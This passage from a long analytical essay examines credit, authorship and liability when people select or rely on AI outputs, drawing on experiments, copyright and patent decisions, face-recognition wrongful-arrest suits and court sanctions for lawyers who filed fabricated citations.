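| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

People in Singapore also gave more credit for using the personalised model than for using the standard one, although a programming error spoiled the no-AI comparison there. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* reports a similar increase in credit for paintings.

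These results fit the prediction by Porsdam Mann and his co-authors that using AI makes it harder to earn credit but no easier to escape blame. Using AI did not significantly reduce Robin's blame in any country, and increased it in Britain. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." Participants also gave more blame for the bad post than credit for the good one, but Earp and colleagues caution that the two ratings used different scales.

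Robin skimmed the post in every version of the story, including the one without AI, so the experiment shows how people judge a careless publisher. They might judge an editor who had checked four drafts against the court record much less harshly. The data also date from mid-2023, when far fewer people had used a language model at work.

People who could lose 12 to 25 points of credit for using AI have a good reason not to disclose it. Ye describes interviews in Chinese newsrooms where journalists hid their AI use from colleagues, who might have seen it as laziness. The firm then has no record of which stories relied on AI, so when one turns out to be false, nobody can easily trace the source of the error.

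Credit also depends on what kind of help the AI gave. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (2025), He, Houde and Weisz asked 155 employees of a large technology company to imagine writing something at work with an AI system or a colleague, and to say what authorship credit that partner should get for various contributions. On average, the employees thought an AI deserved no credit for correcting spelling, an acknowledgement for checking facts, second authorship for adding new ideas, and equal authorship for turning the person's notes into a coherent text. If the AI wrote the whole text on request, they considered it the main author and thought the person deserved only an acknowledgement. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing, likewise concludes from earlier research that people don't judge creative contributions by amount alone.

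The AI usually got less credit than a colleague for the same work. A colleague who wrote the whole text was considered its sole author, but an AI that did the same was not. Some of the credit the AI does not get may go to the person working with it, which could benefit an editor who picks from its drafts.

He and colleagues did not ask about choosing among drafts. In the nearest case they covered, a person asks for a complete text and gets only an acknowledgement. A skilled choice between several texts would presumably earn somewhat more credit. The respondents may also not be typical, since almost a third worked on generative AI.

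### Mock jurors and the doctor who overrules an AI

In medicine, researchers have tested whether potential jurors judge a doctor more harshly for following an AI's advice or for overruling it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a case. An AI system recommends either a standard or a nonstandard treatment, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, using a case in which a doctor chooses the chemotherapy dose for a patient with ovarian cancer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful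 practitioners could have made the same decision.

The Americans' average ratings were:

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, doctors were rated about 0.4 points higher when the AI had recommended it. The lowest-rated doctor rejected the AI's advice to give standard care and gave a nonstandard dose instead. A doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice was rated no higher than one who followed its advice to give a nonstandard dose. Legal scholars had expected that following unusual advice from an AI would expose doctors to liability, but these ratings suggest that the advice offers some protection.

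German physicians' views matter here because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The AI's support raised the physicians' ratings by about three quarters of a point for the nonstandard dose but made no significant difference for the standard dose. Among German laypeople, it raised ratings by 0.3 points for the standard dose and by almost nothing for the nonstandard one.

Tacconelli and colleagues describe accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as statistically equivalent, but they counted any difference under half a standard deviation as equivalent. That margin is wide enough to include the largest gap among the Americans, 0.71 points. Even the worst-rated decision scored above the middle of the scale.

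A real trial would also differ from a short written case. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, which is not about AI, quotes Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once someone has pointed out a missed tumour on a scan, it is hard to persuade jurors that a trained radiologist could excusably have overlooked it. An AI's warning could make this hindsight worse. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals keep permanent records of what the AI marked on each image, so a radiologist who wrongly dismissed a mark would leave evidence of the warning. The news firm's editor would be in the same position after clicking past an alert about the accountant.

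Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible for an AI's mistakes. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm from an AI system, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### How far these judgments are evidence of responsibility

In the United States, jurors decide whether a doctor acted reasonably, so the opinions of potential jurors are fairly direct evidence about legal liability. But jurors would normally hear experts and deliberate first, so the ratings indicate what they might think beforehand rather than what they would decide.

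Popular opinion does not determine who is morally responsible. British participants blamed Robin more for using AI and American participants did not, although both groups judged the same act. One group may have been mistaken, or publishing unchecked AI text may break a stronger social norm in Britain. The ratings do not show which explanation is right.

The form of the question also limits the answers participants can give. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants move a slider between "you" and an AI or a co-worker to show who was most responsible. They can only assign more responsibility to one by assigning less to the other, though Kiener denies that responsibility has to work this way. Faas and colleagues asked for separate ratings, so their participants could hold the overseer, the AI and the developer all highly responsible.

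People may also put most of the blame on whoever acted last. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged cases of hacking that involved a person and an AI, and where the level of agency was intermediate, they put more blame on whichever of the two had carried out the hacking. Readers who think this way would blame the editor who published the accusation rather than the manager who had cut the time for checking. The experiments on choosers and publishers do little to correct for this, and they cannot show that people think the deployer blameless, because they did not ask participants to judge the deployer. Robin has no employer in the story, the mock jurors rated only the doctor, and Faas and colleagues list the absence of the deploying organisation as a limitation of their study.

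How responsible people feel still affects how they work. Skitka's students made more errors when they believed that the aid had taken over the monitoring, so a firm has a practical reason to want its editors to feel responsible. The drone experiment suggests that a firm could easily produce this feeling by adding options that make no difference. That might make editors more careful, but it would give them no more power to keep a false story out, and they would feel guilty about errors they could not have prevented.

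Better records of who did what would correct some mistaken impressions, as they did for the ten people who planned trips, but they would not settle what each person deserves. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and review how two students had used a language model for an assignment. Both graders saw the same logs and analysis, and they broadly agreed on what the AI had done. But for one student, one grader cut the mark to 0 and the other left it at 100.

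## Whether choosing an output makes someone its author

Graders and mock jurors can give a chooser a little credit or a lot, but under copyright law a person either is or is not the author of each part of a work. This matters because the author, or the author's employer, is the first owner of the right to copy and distribute that part. If the editor is the author of the item about the accountant, the news firm can stop a rival from reprinting it, but if nobody is, anyone may copy it.

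American copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, and requires a human author. In March 2025, a federal appeals court applied the human-author requirement to an image that Stephen Thaler had attributed entirely to his "Creativity Machine". According to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), the Supreme Court declined to hear his case a year later. Thaler had claimed no creative role for himself, so the appeals court did not have to decide how large a role a person must play to count as the author.

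### Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen claims a large role in creating *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image he made in 2022 with Midjourney, a program that generates images from written prompts. The image won an award at the Colorado State Fair. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its brief in the lawsuit that followed, sets out his account of the process. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney produced four images. He chose one, had the program make four variations of it, and accepted one of those. Then he retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it.

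Allen's prompts produced four images each, which gave him about 2,500 candidates. Picking one of them supplies at most about 11 bits of information, and picking one of four variations supplies two more. His prompts probably supplied far more, but nobody can check how much because he refused to disclose them, saying that could be like explaining a magic trick.

Allen's application did not mention AI. The examiner learned that he had used it because the picture had made national news. The examiner offered to consider registering Allen's own changes if he excluded the Midjourney image from his claim, but Allen declined. *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*, a case tracker by the law firm McBrayer, lists a refusal in December 2022, two more in 2023 and Allen's lawsuit in September 2024.

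The Office's formal reason for refusing Allen's application was that it lacked a disclaimer. He needed one only if he was not the author of the Midjourney image, so the dispute still depends on authorship. Because the court is reviewing an agency's decision, a win for Allen might only require the Office to reconsider his application.

Both sides had finished their written arguments by the spring of 2026, and McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as pending on May 28, and no news of a ruling had appeared by early December.

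### Authorship by adoption

Allen argues that an author can adopt results that they neither planned nor controlled, a theory known as *authorship by adoption*. He does not claim that his prompts specified everything in the picture. His main precedent is *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts*, a 1951 appeals court decision that protected engravings of out-of-copyright paintings because the engravings differed from the paintings. The court added that the differences could even be accidents, caused by bad eyesight or by a clap of thunder that startled the engraver. It said that after hitting on such a variation, "the 'author' may adopt it as his and copyright it".

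The Copyright Office replies that this was a passing remark about the engraver's own work. An engraver whose hand slips because of bad eyesight or thunder has still cut the plate, which is different from adopting a picture that something else made. The Office compares Allen to a builder who gave a designer a thumbnail sketch of a house and approved the finished plans. A court held that the builder had not authored the plans. Allen conceded that picking one shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

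The Office has the better reading of *Alfred Bell*. Photography is a harder comparison. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that Napoleon Sarony was the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde, although a camera formed the image, because Sarony arranged the pose, costume and light. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports that Allen relies on this case and argues that unforeseen results are a normal part of creative work. Photographers do benefit from luck, and the law doesn't require them to predict where a bird will be when the shutter opens.

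But a photographer is the author of a lucky picture because of how she took it, not because she picked it. If she takes 500 pictures of a bird and keeps one, she generally owns the copyright in all 500, including those she never looks at, because she chose the position, the exposure and the moment for each. The analogy therefore helps Allen only if his prompts resemble setting up a camera, and his choice among the results doesn't strengthen it.

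The Office argues that prompts give much less control than a camera does, and cites "celadon owl pitcher", a prompt for which Midjourney produced twelve quite different green owls. That is weak evidence about Allen, whose prompts also described the tone, colours and composition. In a more telling example, someone used a longer prompt to request an elderly woman named Raya as a hologram inside a Star Trek spaceship, and Midjourney drew a woman who wasn't old, in a generic science-fiction setting. The Office could not make the same comparison for Allen's prompts because he had kept them secret.

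The Office has not always explained control in the same way. Morrison Foerster's *Copyright Office Denies Claim to Copyright in Generative AI Images* criticises an earlier decision letter for reasoning that users don't control an image if they can't predict how it will look. Many photographs would fail that test. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) instead focuses on how much the person controlled, whether or not they could predict the outcome. Jackson Pollock could not foresee where every drop would land, but he chose the colours and layers and applied the paint himself.

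Whether the user could predict the output is a better test, and repeating a prompt does not show that they could. Many image generators let users fix the random starting point, so that the same prompt gives the same image every time. But a user who has never seen that image still doesn't know what it will look like.

Treating the adoption of an output as authorship would also risk giving people ownership of ideas. The Copyright Office's report cites the law professor Daniel Gervais, who imagines walking into a gallery to look for a painting of an elephant at sunset with trees in the distance. Finding a painting that fits the idea doesn't make the visitor its author. If it did, two visitors with the same idea could both claim authorship of the same painting.

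### Why one pick fails and many edits succeed

The report agrees with the Kernochan Center, a copyright research centre at Columbia Law School, that choosing a single output "is not itself a creative act". But the Office has registered thousands of works made with AI, and some of their creators did little more than choose among outputs. The table compares Allen's picture with four other works.

| Work | What the person did | What the Office accepted |
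|---|---|---|
| *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* | Entered at least 624 prompts, chose one image and retouched it | Nothing, though it offered to consider the retouching |
| *Zarya of the Dawn* | Wrote a comic book and arranged Midjourney images on its pages | The text and the arrangement, but not the images |
| *Rose Enigma* | Drew a mask with roses and had AI make it look realistic | The parts of the drawing still visible in the result |
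| *Suryast* | Photographed a sunset and had AI restyle it after Van Gogh | Nothing |
| *A Single Piece of American Cheese* | Regenerated about 35 parts of an AI image, choosing a result for each | The selection and arrangement of the parts |

*Zarya* and *American Cheese* received copyright protection under an old rule about compilations. The editor of a poetry anthology can own the copyright in the selection and order of the poems without owning any of the poems. Kris Kashtanova, who made *Zarya*, entered hundreds or thousands of prompts, but the Copyright Office did not protect the resulting images. It did protect the arrangement of images and text across the pages, because that was Kashtanova's own creative work. Under this decision, copying whole pages of the comic takes something Kashtanova owns, but copying a single picture does not.

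The registration of *American Cheese* extends the rule to choices made within a single picture. Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI image company Invoke, started with a generated image, then marked one area at a time and had the software regenerate it. The Office first refused to register the picture, but did so in January 2025 after the company supplied a time-lapse video of the process. The registration covers how Keirsey selected and combined the parts, so anyone can still copy an individual part.

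A single chosen output can't be a compilation because there is nothing to arrange it with. The Copyright Office also generally refuses to register compilations of only two or three elements. An editor who publishes one of four drafts unchanged has no claim to the text, but one who selects eight paragraphs from the drafts and reorders them may own that arrangement, along with any original passages they wrote. If the scoring program had selected and ordered the paragraphs, the editor would have no claim to the arrangement.

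The decisions on *Rose Enigma* and *Suryast* depended instead on whether the person's own earlier work was still visible in the output. The Office decided that Kashtanova's drawing was still visible in *Rose Enigma*, but that Ankit Sahni's photograph was not visible in *Suryast*. Sahni sued in May 2026. IP & Media Law Updates says his case may be stronger than Allen's because he began with his own photograph, which makes it unclear what he should have to disclaim.

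### Does the line between prompting and editing hold?

Allen entered 624 prompts and Keirsey made about 35 edits, yet only Keirsey's picture is registered for copyright. Effort can't explain the difference, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that effort is not a basis for American copyright.

Keirsey could keep part of an image while changing the rest, such as keeping a good face and replacing only the hair. Allen mostly had to accept a whole image or try again. The Office points out in its brief that nothing in the record suggests that his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th.

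Suppose that each of 35 regenerated parts of an image came in four versions. The person would look at only 140 versions but could combine them in 4^35 ways, or about a billion trillion. Choosing one combination supplies up to 70 bits of information, compared with 13 for Allen's picks. Someone who could only generate whole images would have almost no chance of getting the same combination.

So the line follows a real difference in control, but "prompting" and "editing" are poor names for its two sides. Midjourney's variations feature also keeps something of the image the user chose. Someone who used it 35 times, picking one of four variations each time, could supply the same 70 bits without ever marking an area. Each choice would build on the last, but the user would never decide where any particular element goes. The Office would therefore probably treat the result like the wildflower garden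 that an appeals court refused to protect in 2011. That answer would be defensible, but only because the user didn't place the elements.

Newer systems make the distinction even harder to draw. A user can now write "make the lamp green and leave everything else alone", and the system will often do it. Although this is a prompt, it gives the user the kind of control that Keirsey had. The Office expressly declines to address such models in its brief, and in its report it limits its conclusion about prompts to the technology generally available in January 2025. A ruling on Allen's 2022 picture could therefore have little application to the way people make images today.

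A count of edits is also easy to inflate. A person could regenerate 35 areas, accept the first result each time, and end up with a picture that might look as carefully assembled as Keirsey's. The Office needs evidence of creative choices as well as the count, so a record of the process can decide a case. Keirsey's company supplied a video of the process, while Allen withheld his prompts.

### Courts elsewhere

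In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the one in Allen's case. A man had made an image with the program Stable Diffusion, using more than 150 prompts, far fewer than Allen used, and then adjusting the result. The court held that he was the image's author because his choice of prompts and his adjustments reflected his own intellectual work. The outcomes differ mainly because the Beijing court asked whether the process showed personal choices, while the US Copyright Office asks whether those choices determined what is in the picture.

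Chinese courts have not accepted every such claim. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect Midjourney images of butterfly-shaped chairs, partly because the designer could not document how the images were made. The Beijing Internet Court also rejected a claim to an image of a cat pendant that year. The claimant had no original records and offered a later reconstruction of the process instead. Claimants there can win based on their prompts, but only if they can show them. Allen might also have lost in Beijing because of his secrecy.

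According to the Copyright Office's report, Japan's 2024 guidelines list the user's choice among several outputs as one factor to consider, alongside the prompts, the number of attempts and any later changes by hand. When a computer generates a work without a human author, a British law from 1988 treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating the work as its author. That could well be the news firm, which set up the system, and the editor who chose the draft might have no claim.

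### Who conceived an invention

Although patent law protects ideas, recognising a good one does not by itself make someone an inventor in the United States. An inventor must be human and must have *conceived* the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. In guidance from November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and applies the usual conception test to the people who use them.

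Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for 1,000 molecules that might block a certain protein, tests them and finds one that works. Before the system produced its list, she had a goal but no definite idea of that molecule. In its 2024 guidance, the patent office warned that merely recognising an AI output as an invention does not necessarily make someone an inventor. In its 2025 guidance, the office withdrew that document and left the question to older case law.

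Those cases offer the chemist limited help. In 1994 an appeals court ruled on patents for using the drug AZT against HIV. Government scientists had run important tests, but the court held that they were not joint inventors on most of the patents, because the drug company's staff had already formed the complete idea. Confirming that someone else's candidate works is not conception. The chemist can answer that no other person had the idea before she did. If a court accepts that answer, choosing could make her an inventor. Otherwise, the molecule may have no inventor, in which case nobody can patent it.

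As in copyright, her claim would be stronger if she added something besides the choice, such as an important change to the molecule or a search designed around her own discovery of how the protein could be blocked.

### Names on a scientific paper

Careers depend on scholarly authorship, although it brings no ownership of an idea. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, requires an author to contribute substantially to the research, help write or critically revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for the work. The committee bars AI systems from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy and integrity. Humans are responsible for everything in the paper, including what an AI system wrote.

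These rules work only if the people who contribute to a paper can also be accountable for it. A researcher who only picks the best of several AI-written analyses and submits it may not have contributed enough to be an author, even though they can approve the paper and agree to be accountable for it. The AI system may have contributed enough, but it can't be accountable, so the rules, applied strictly, would leave the paper with no eligible author.

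In a November 2026 paper that comes close to this situation, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song gave a fast, non-random method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. This solved a problem that had been open for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). They describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

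That part deserves credit, because readers can use a proof only if they can trust and follow it, and three people who have checked every step can defend the paper in a way that someone who merely picked it could not. But readers who see three human names on a byline would normally assume that those three people had the ideas. The statement corrects that impression without putting a machine on the byline. It also exposes the three to a loss of credit, since participants in Earp and colleagues' experiment gave Robin less credit when Robin used AI. A rule that relies on such disclosure therefore needs to make it compulsory.

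Under copyright law, however, authorship of the same paper would depend on who wrote the sentences, not on who found the method. If the three authors wrote the explanation themselves, they are its authors in the full legal sense, even though the main ideas came from an AI system.

### Credit by degrees

In *Diffusing the Creator*, Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2023) argue that an AI output has a group of creators rather than a single one. The group can include the user, the developers, the people whose work trained the model and sometimes the AI system itself. Each one's claim to credit depends on their contribution, judged by criteria such as control, originality and effort.

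This approach describes Allen's picture better than either side in his lawsuit does. Allen would get some credit for the concept, the long search and the final choice. The makers of Midjourney and the artists whose pictures it learned from would also get some. Keirsey would get more than Allen because he controlled more of the detail, but no single edit would make him an author. A gallery could use this approach when writing a label.

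The framework is harder to use for ownership than for credit, where a rough answer is often good enough. Someone who wants to print the picture on a T-shirt needs to know whose permission to ask, and can't negotiate with every artist in the training data. The framework also counts effort, which American copyright ignores, and two fair-minded people could weigh effort against originality quite differently. The graders who gave the same student 0 and 100 had similar trouble. Courts need a cut-off, and the Copyright Office's demand for control over the expression is reasonable as long as the Office looks at what the person actually did.

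### Not the author, but still liable

An editor who publishes one of four drafts unchanged probably isn't its author, but can still be liable for the false statement in it. Authorship depends on where the words came from, while liability for a false statement depends largely on who published it and how careful they were. The editor's choice can therefore matter a great deal to the accountant's claim but have no effect on copyright.

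Copyright law itself can hold people liable for works they did not author. Suppose Midjourney produced an image that closely copied a living artist's painting, and Allen sold prints of it. He could be liable for infringement even if he had never known of the painting, because American law requires only that he made or sold copies of a protected work. Not being the image's author would be no defence. The disclaimer the Office wanted from him would not have protected him either, because it would only have limited the copyright he could claim.

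The two rules protect different people. Denying Allen ownership of the Midjourney image leaves everyone else free to use it. Holding an editor liable for a published accusation gives the person accused someone to sue. If editors were liable only for text they had authored, a firm could avoid paying damages for false stories by having its editors publish AI drafts unchanged.

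## The duty to check an output before acting on it

An editor who did not write a false accusation can still be negligent in acting on it. Whether the editor was negligent depends on what a reasonable editor would have checked first, given how likely an error was, how much harm it could do and how much effort it would have taken to catch. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Under his formula, skipping a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

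Suppose 2% of the news firm's drafts contain the false accusation, publishing it would cost the accountant $50,000, and a ten-minute look at the source documents would catch it nine times out of ten. The check prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × $50,000, or $900, and costs perhaps $10 of the editor's time. Courts rarely calculate this explicitly, but an editor who skipped the check would have a weak defense. It would not help much that rival newsrooms skip it too. In 1932 Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio to receive weather warnings, although most tug owners did not supply one.

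Obeying a machine without checking is sometimes reasonable. The cheese factory operator was not careless in obeying a false alert, because the alerts were almost always right. The editor has much more reason to check, because language models often make things up and the source document is easy to open.

Asking someone else to check can also satisfy the duty. In *Wilsher v Essex*, an English case from the 1980s, a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, then asked a more senior doctor to check it. The senior doctor missed the mistake. The Court of Appeal held the junior to the standard of his post, despite his inexperience, but found that he had met it by asking. The senior doctor also owed the baby a duty, so a responsible person had taken over the check. When someone asks an AI system instead, no responsible person takes over the check, which is a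 large part of why "the AI said so" rarely works as an excuse.

### Osorio v. Kilmer

On August 30, 2024, a man tried to cash a fake check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, and left when the teller refused. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) describes what happened next, according to the lawsuit. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition software, which returned an old booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man. Kilmer chose Osorio, for reasons the lawsuit does not explain, and did nothing further to confirm the match. Osorio says that he and the man at the bank looked very different.

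Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where he spent more than two weeks in jail before his release on bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges that May, after he proved he had been at work in Nebraska at the time of the crime. He sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

In November 2026 the federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, let the suit proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes him as writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He compared an unverified match to shaking a Magic 8 Ball. He also refused Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right so clearly established that any reasonable official would have known of it. Kilmer had argued that the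 case involved no such right.

The ruling came early in the case, and a judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and may still show that he did more checking than the plaintiff claims.

Osorio's claim also differs from an ordinary negligence claim because it rests on the Fourth Amendment, which requires police to have probable cause for an arrest. Probable cause means reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. A judge's warrant usually protects the officer who asked for it. To overcome that protection, a plaintiff generally has to show that the officer misled the judge deliberately or recklessly, which is harder to prove than carelessness.

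Kilmer wrote in his warrant application that he had used "investigatory tools" and did not mention the software. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that he would not have got the warrant if he had given a full account. The omission did further harm, beyond that of the failure to check, because it stopped a second person from checking. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes how police can hide an AI step in a report behind a phrase such as "subsequent investigation", so that the defence never learns there was a match to challenge.

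### Why a match is not enough

At most one of the two men could have been the man at the bank. If the evidence favoured neither of them, the chance that it was Osorio was at most 50%. If there was, say, a 40% chance that the real culprit was in neither set of photos, that chance fell to 30%.

Even software that wrongly matches only one pair of faces in a million will produce about ten wrong matches when it compares one face with ten million photos. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy for police permits only algorithms evaluated by a federal standards agency and leaves a blank for each department to fill in a minimum accuracy. These requirements are sensible when buying software, but a detective cannot tell from the minimum accuracy how likely a particular match is to be right.

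Low odds alone don't explain the ruling, though. In 2003 the Supreme Court allowed police to arrest all three men in a car where officers had found cocaine, although nothing showed whose it was. One chance in three was enough there, and the odds here were nearly the same, at 30%. But the three men were in the car with the drugs, while only the software connected Osorio with the bank, or even with Kentucky.

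Kiel Brennan-Marquez gives a more general answer. In *Plausible Cause* (2017), he argues that probable cause depends on explanation, not statistics. Police must be able to explain why the facts they observed suggest a crime, so that a judge can examine the explanation. He imagines officers who ask for a warrant to search an apartment because a tool picked out its address. In his view, a high success rate for the tool would not be enough if it were their only evidence. In *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* (2017), Selbst is more favorable to machines and insists that an explanation must be tied to a particular question.

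Selbst's point is useful for a person choosing among candidates. A detective might be able to explain in general terms how face recognition works but not why he picked this man over the other, which was the question that mattered to Osorio. Similarly, an editor might be able to describe the scoring program but not say why they believed the draft.

The supporting evidence must also be independent of the match. Showing a witness the photo that the software found is a poor check, because the software searches for people who resemble the culprit and may well have found an innocent lookalike. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group, made this argument in a brief supporting a woman who sued over her arrest in Detroit. The group called an identification based solely on a face recognition result inherently suggestive. Osorio's work records were a much better test because they did not depend on his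 face.

It can be hard to say how much independent evidence is enough. In an Ohio murder case, *State v. Tolbert*, a search returned "multiple photos of multiple people", according to the ACLU of Ohio. Cleveland police focused on one of them and did not tell the judge who issued the search warrant that they had used face recognition. The trial judge threw out the evidence from the search, and prosecutors appealed. Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* reports that they argued the match was only one part of a larger investigation and that ordinary detective work had reinforced it. If so, the police could have told the judge about both the match and the detective work.

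Telling the judge about AI use can also hurt the police's case. In November 2026 an Arizona judge released a drunk-driving suspect after learning that the arresting officer had used AI to help write the arrest report. Henderson (2026) reports in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* that the judge did not find probable cause. Some officers may decide to say nothing as a result, but *Osorio* suggests that this would be unwise, since the detective's silence became part of the case against the detective.

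### When blame moves from the officer to the department

Florence's police department had a rule that a face match was only a lead and could not establish a suspect's identity on its own. Kilmer is accused of ignoring it. In Reno, Nevada, the officer says nobody had taught him any such rule.

Face recognition software at the Peppermill casino wrongly matched a customer, Jason Killinger, to another person. Killinger showed valid identification, but a Reno officer, Richard Jager, arrested him for trespassing, and he was held for about four hours. Jager testified in January 2026 that he took full responsibility for the arrest. According to the amended complaint, quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Jager agreed that an arrest based on face recognition required corroboration and that there was none. This Is Reno (2026) reported that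 he also acknowledged having received no training on face recognition.

If Jager worked for a private company, his employer would normally have to pay for his wrongs at work, but since 1978 the Supreme Court has held that a city is liable under federal civil rights law only for its own policies and customs, not simply because it employs the officer. Poor training can count as a policy, but only if the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights. Proving deliberate indifference usually requires a pattern of similar violations, or a need for training so obvious that ignoring it amounts to indifference.

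Killinger's lawyer says that Reno officers were making such arrests "on a regular basis". If she can prove that, the city had been warned of the problem. The casino has settled, according to IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*. The ACLU and the Innocence Project have since taken up Killinger's cause. Burt (2026) writes in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* that the city's liability depends on training.

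Jager's admission helps Killinger against both defendants. Jager concedes that the arrest was wrong, and his lack of training helps explain how a police officer could look at a valid ID and still believe the software. A city also cannot claim qualified immunity, so it may have to pay even where immunity would protect an officer. But the lack of training only partly excuses Jager, because it takes no technical knowledge to see that a driver's licence in another name is a reason to stop and check.

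A Florida lawsuit also seeks to hold a senior official responsible. Robert Dillon told police that he had been more than 300 miles away when a man tried to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Police arrested him anyway, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* describes a face match as the key evidence they used against his alibi. Dillon was later cleared, and in June 2026 he sued the city and the Jacksonville sheriff, whose office runs face searches for other police forces. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) describes the sheriff as the final policymaker on quality control for search results, including those his office passes on.

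The original complaint also named the sheriff of Pinellas County, whose office operates the search system for agencies across Florida. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) no longer lists him. The remaining defendants are two individuals, the city, and another sheriff, who is responsible for passing on results. The amended complaint alleges that police ignored checks, such as data from licence plate readers, or left them out of the warrant application.

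*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a second man, whom it calls Nick, who was wrongly arrested after an investigation by the same sheriff's officers. Repeated mistakes make it harder for a department to blame one careless officer. But they help a plaintiff prove indifference only if they happened before the plaintiff's own arrest, because a department cannot have ignored a warning it had not yet received.

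### Lawyers who file invented cases

Lawyers have less excuse than detectives for not checking an output, since they can usually look up a case in minutes. The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case about a passenger's injury claim. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and it generated several fake court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without reading any of the cases it cited.

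Schwartz had tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT said it was. When the judge demanded copies of the decisions, the lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two men and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but wrote, in a passage quoted in *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, that a fake opinion "is not 'existing law'". He added that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem when the other side first questioned the citations.

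Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a document certifies, after an inquiry that was "reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer who signs without making any inquiry therefore breaks the rule, even if every citation came from a trusted colleague.

Warnings have not stopped people from including invented material in court filings. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 decisions worldwide about such filings, many of which came from people without a lawyer.

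Courts have gradually worked out how to treat everyone who signs a filing. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a 2025 case in Wyoming, eight of the nine cases cited in a filing did not exist. The court fined the drafter, who had used his firm's own AI tool, $3,000 and removed him from the case. It fined two colleagues $1,000 each for signing the filing without reading it. The difference is reasonable because only the drafter knew where the citations came from, though either colleague could have found the problem by looking up a single case.

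In *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in Alabama the same year, the judge thought fines were no longer enough of a deterrent. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers and disqualified them from the case. One had put ChatGPT's citations into the filings. The others, including the leader of the practice group, had let the filings go out under their names without checking them. She did not punish the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and responded properly once the error came to light. Rule 11 normally makes a firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations, but the judge was using other powers that let her punish the lawyers alone. An organisation that gave clear instructions was therefore in a better position than the people who disobeyed them, which resembles the result Florence would hope for and Reno may not get.

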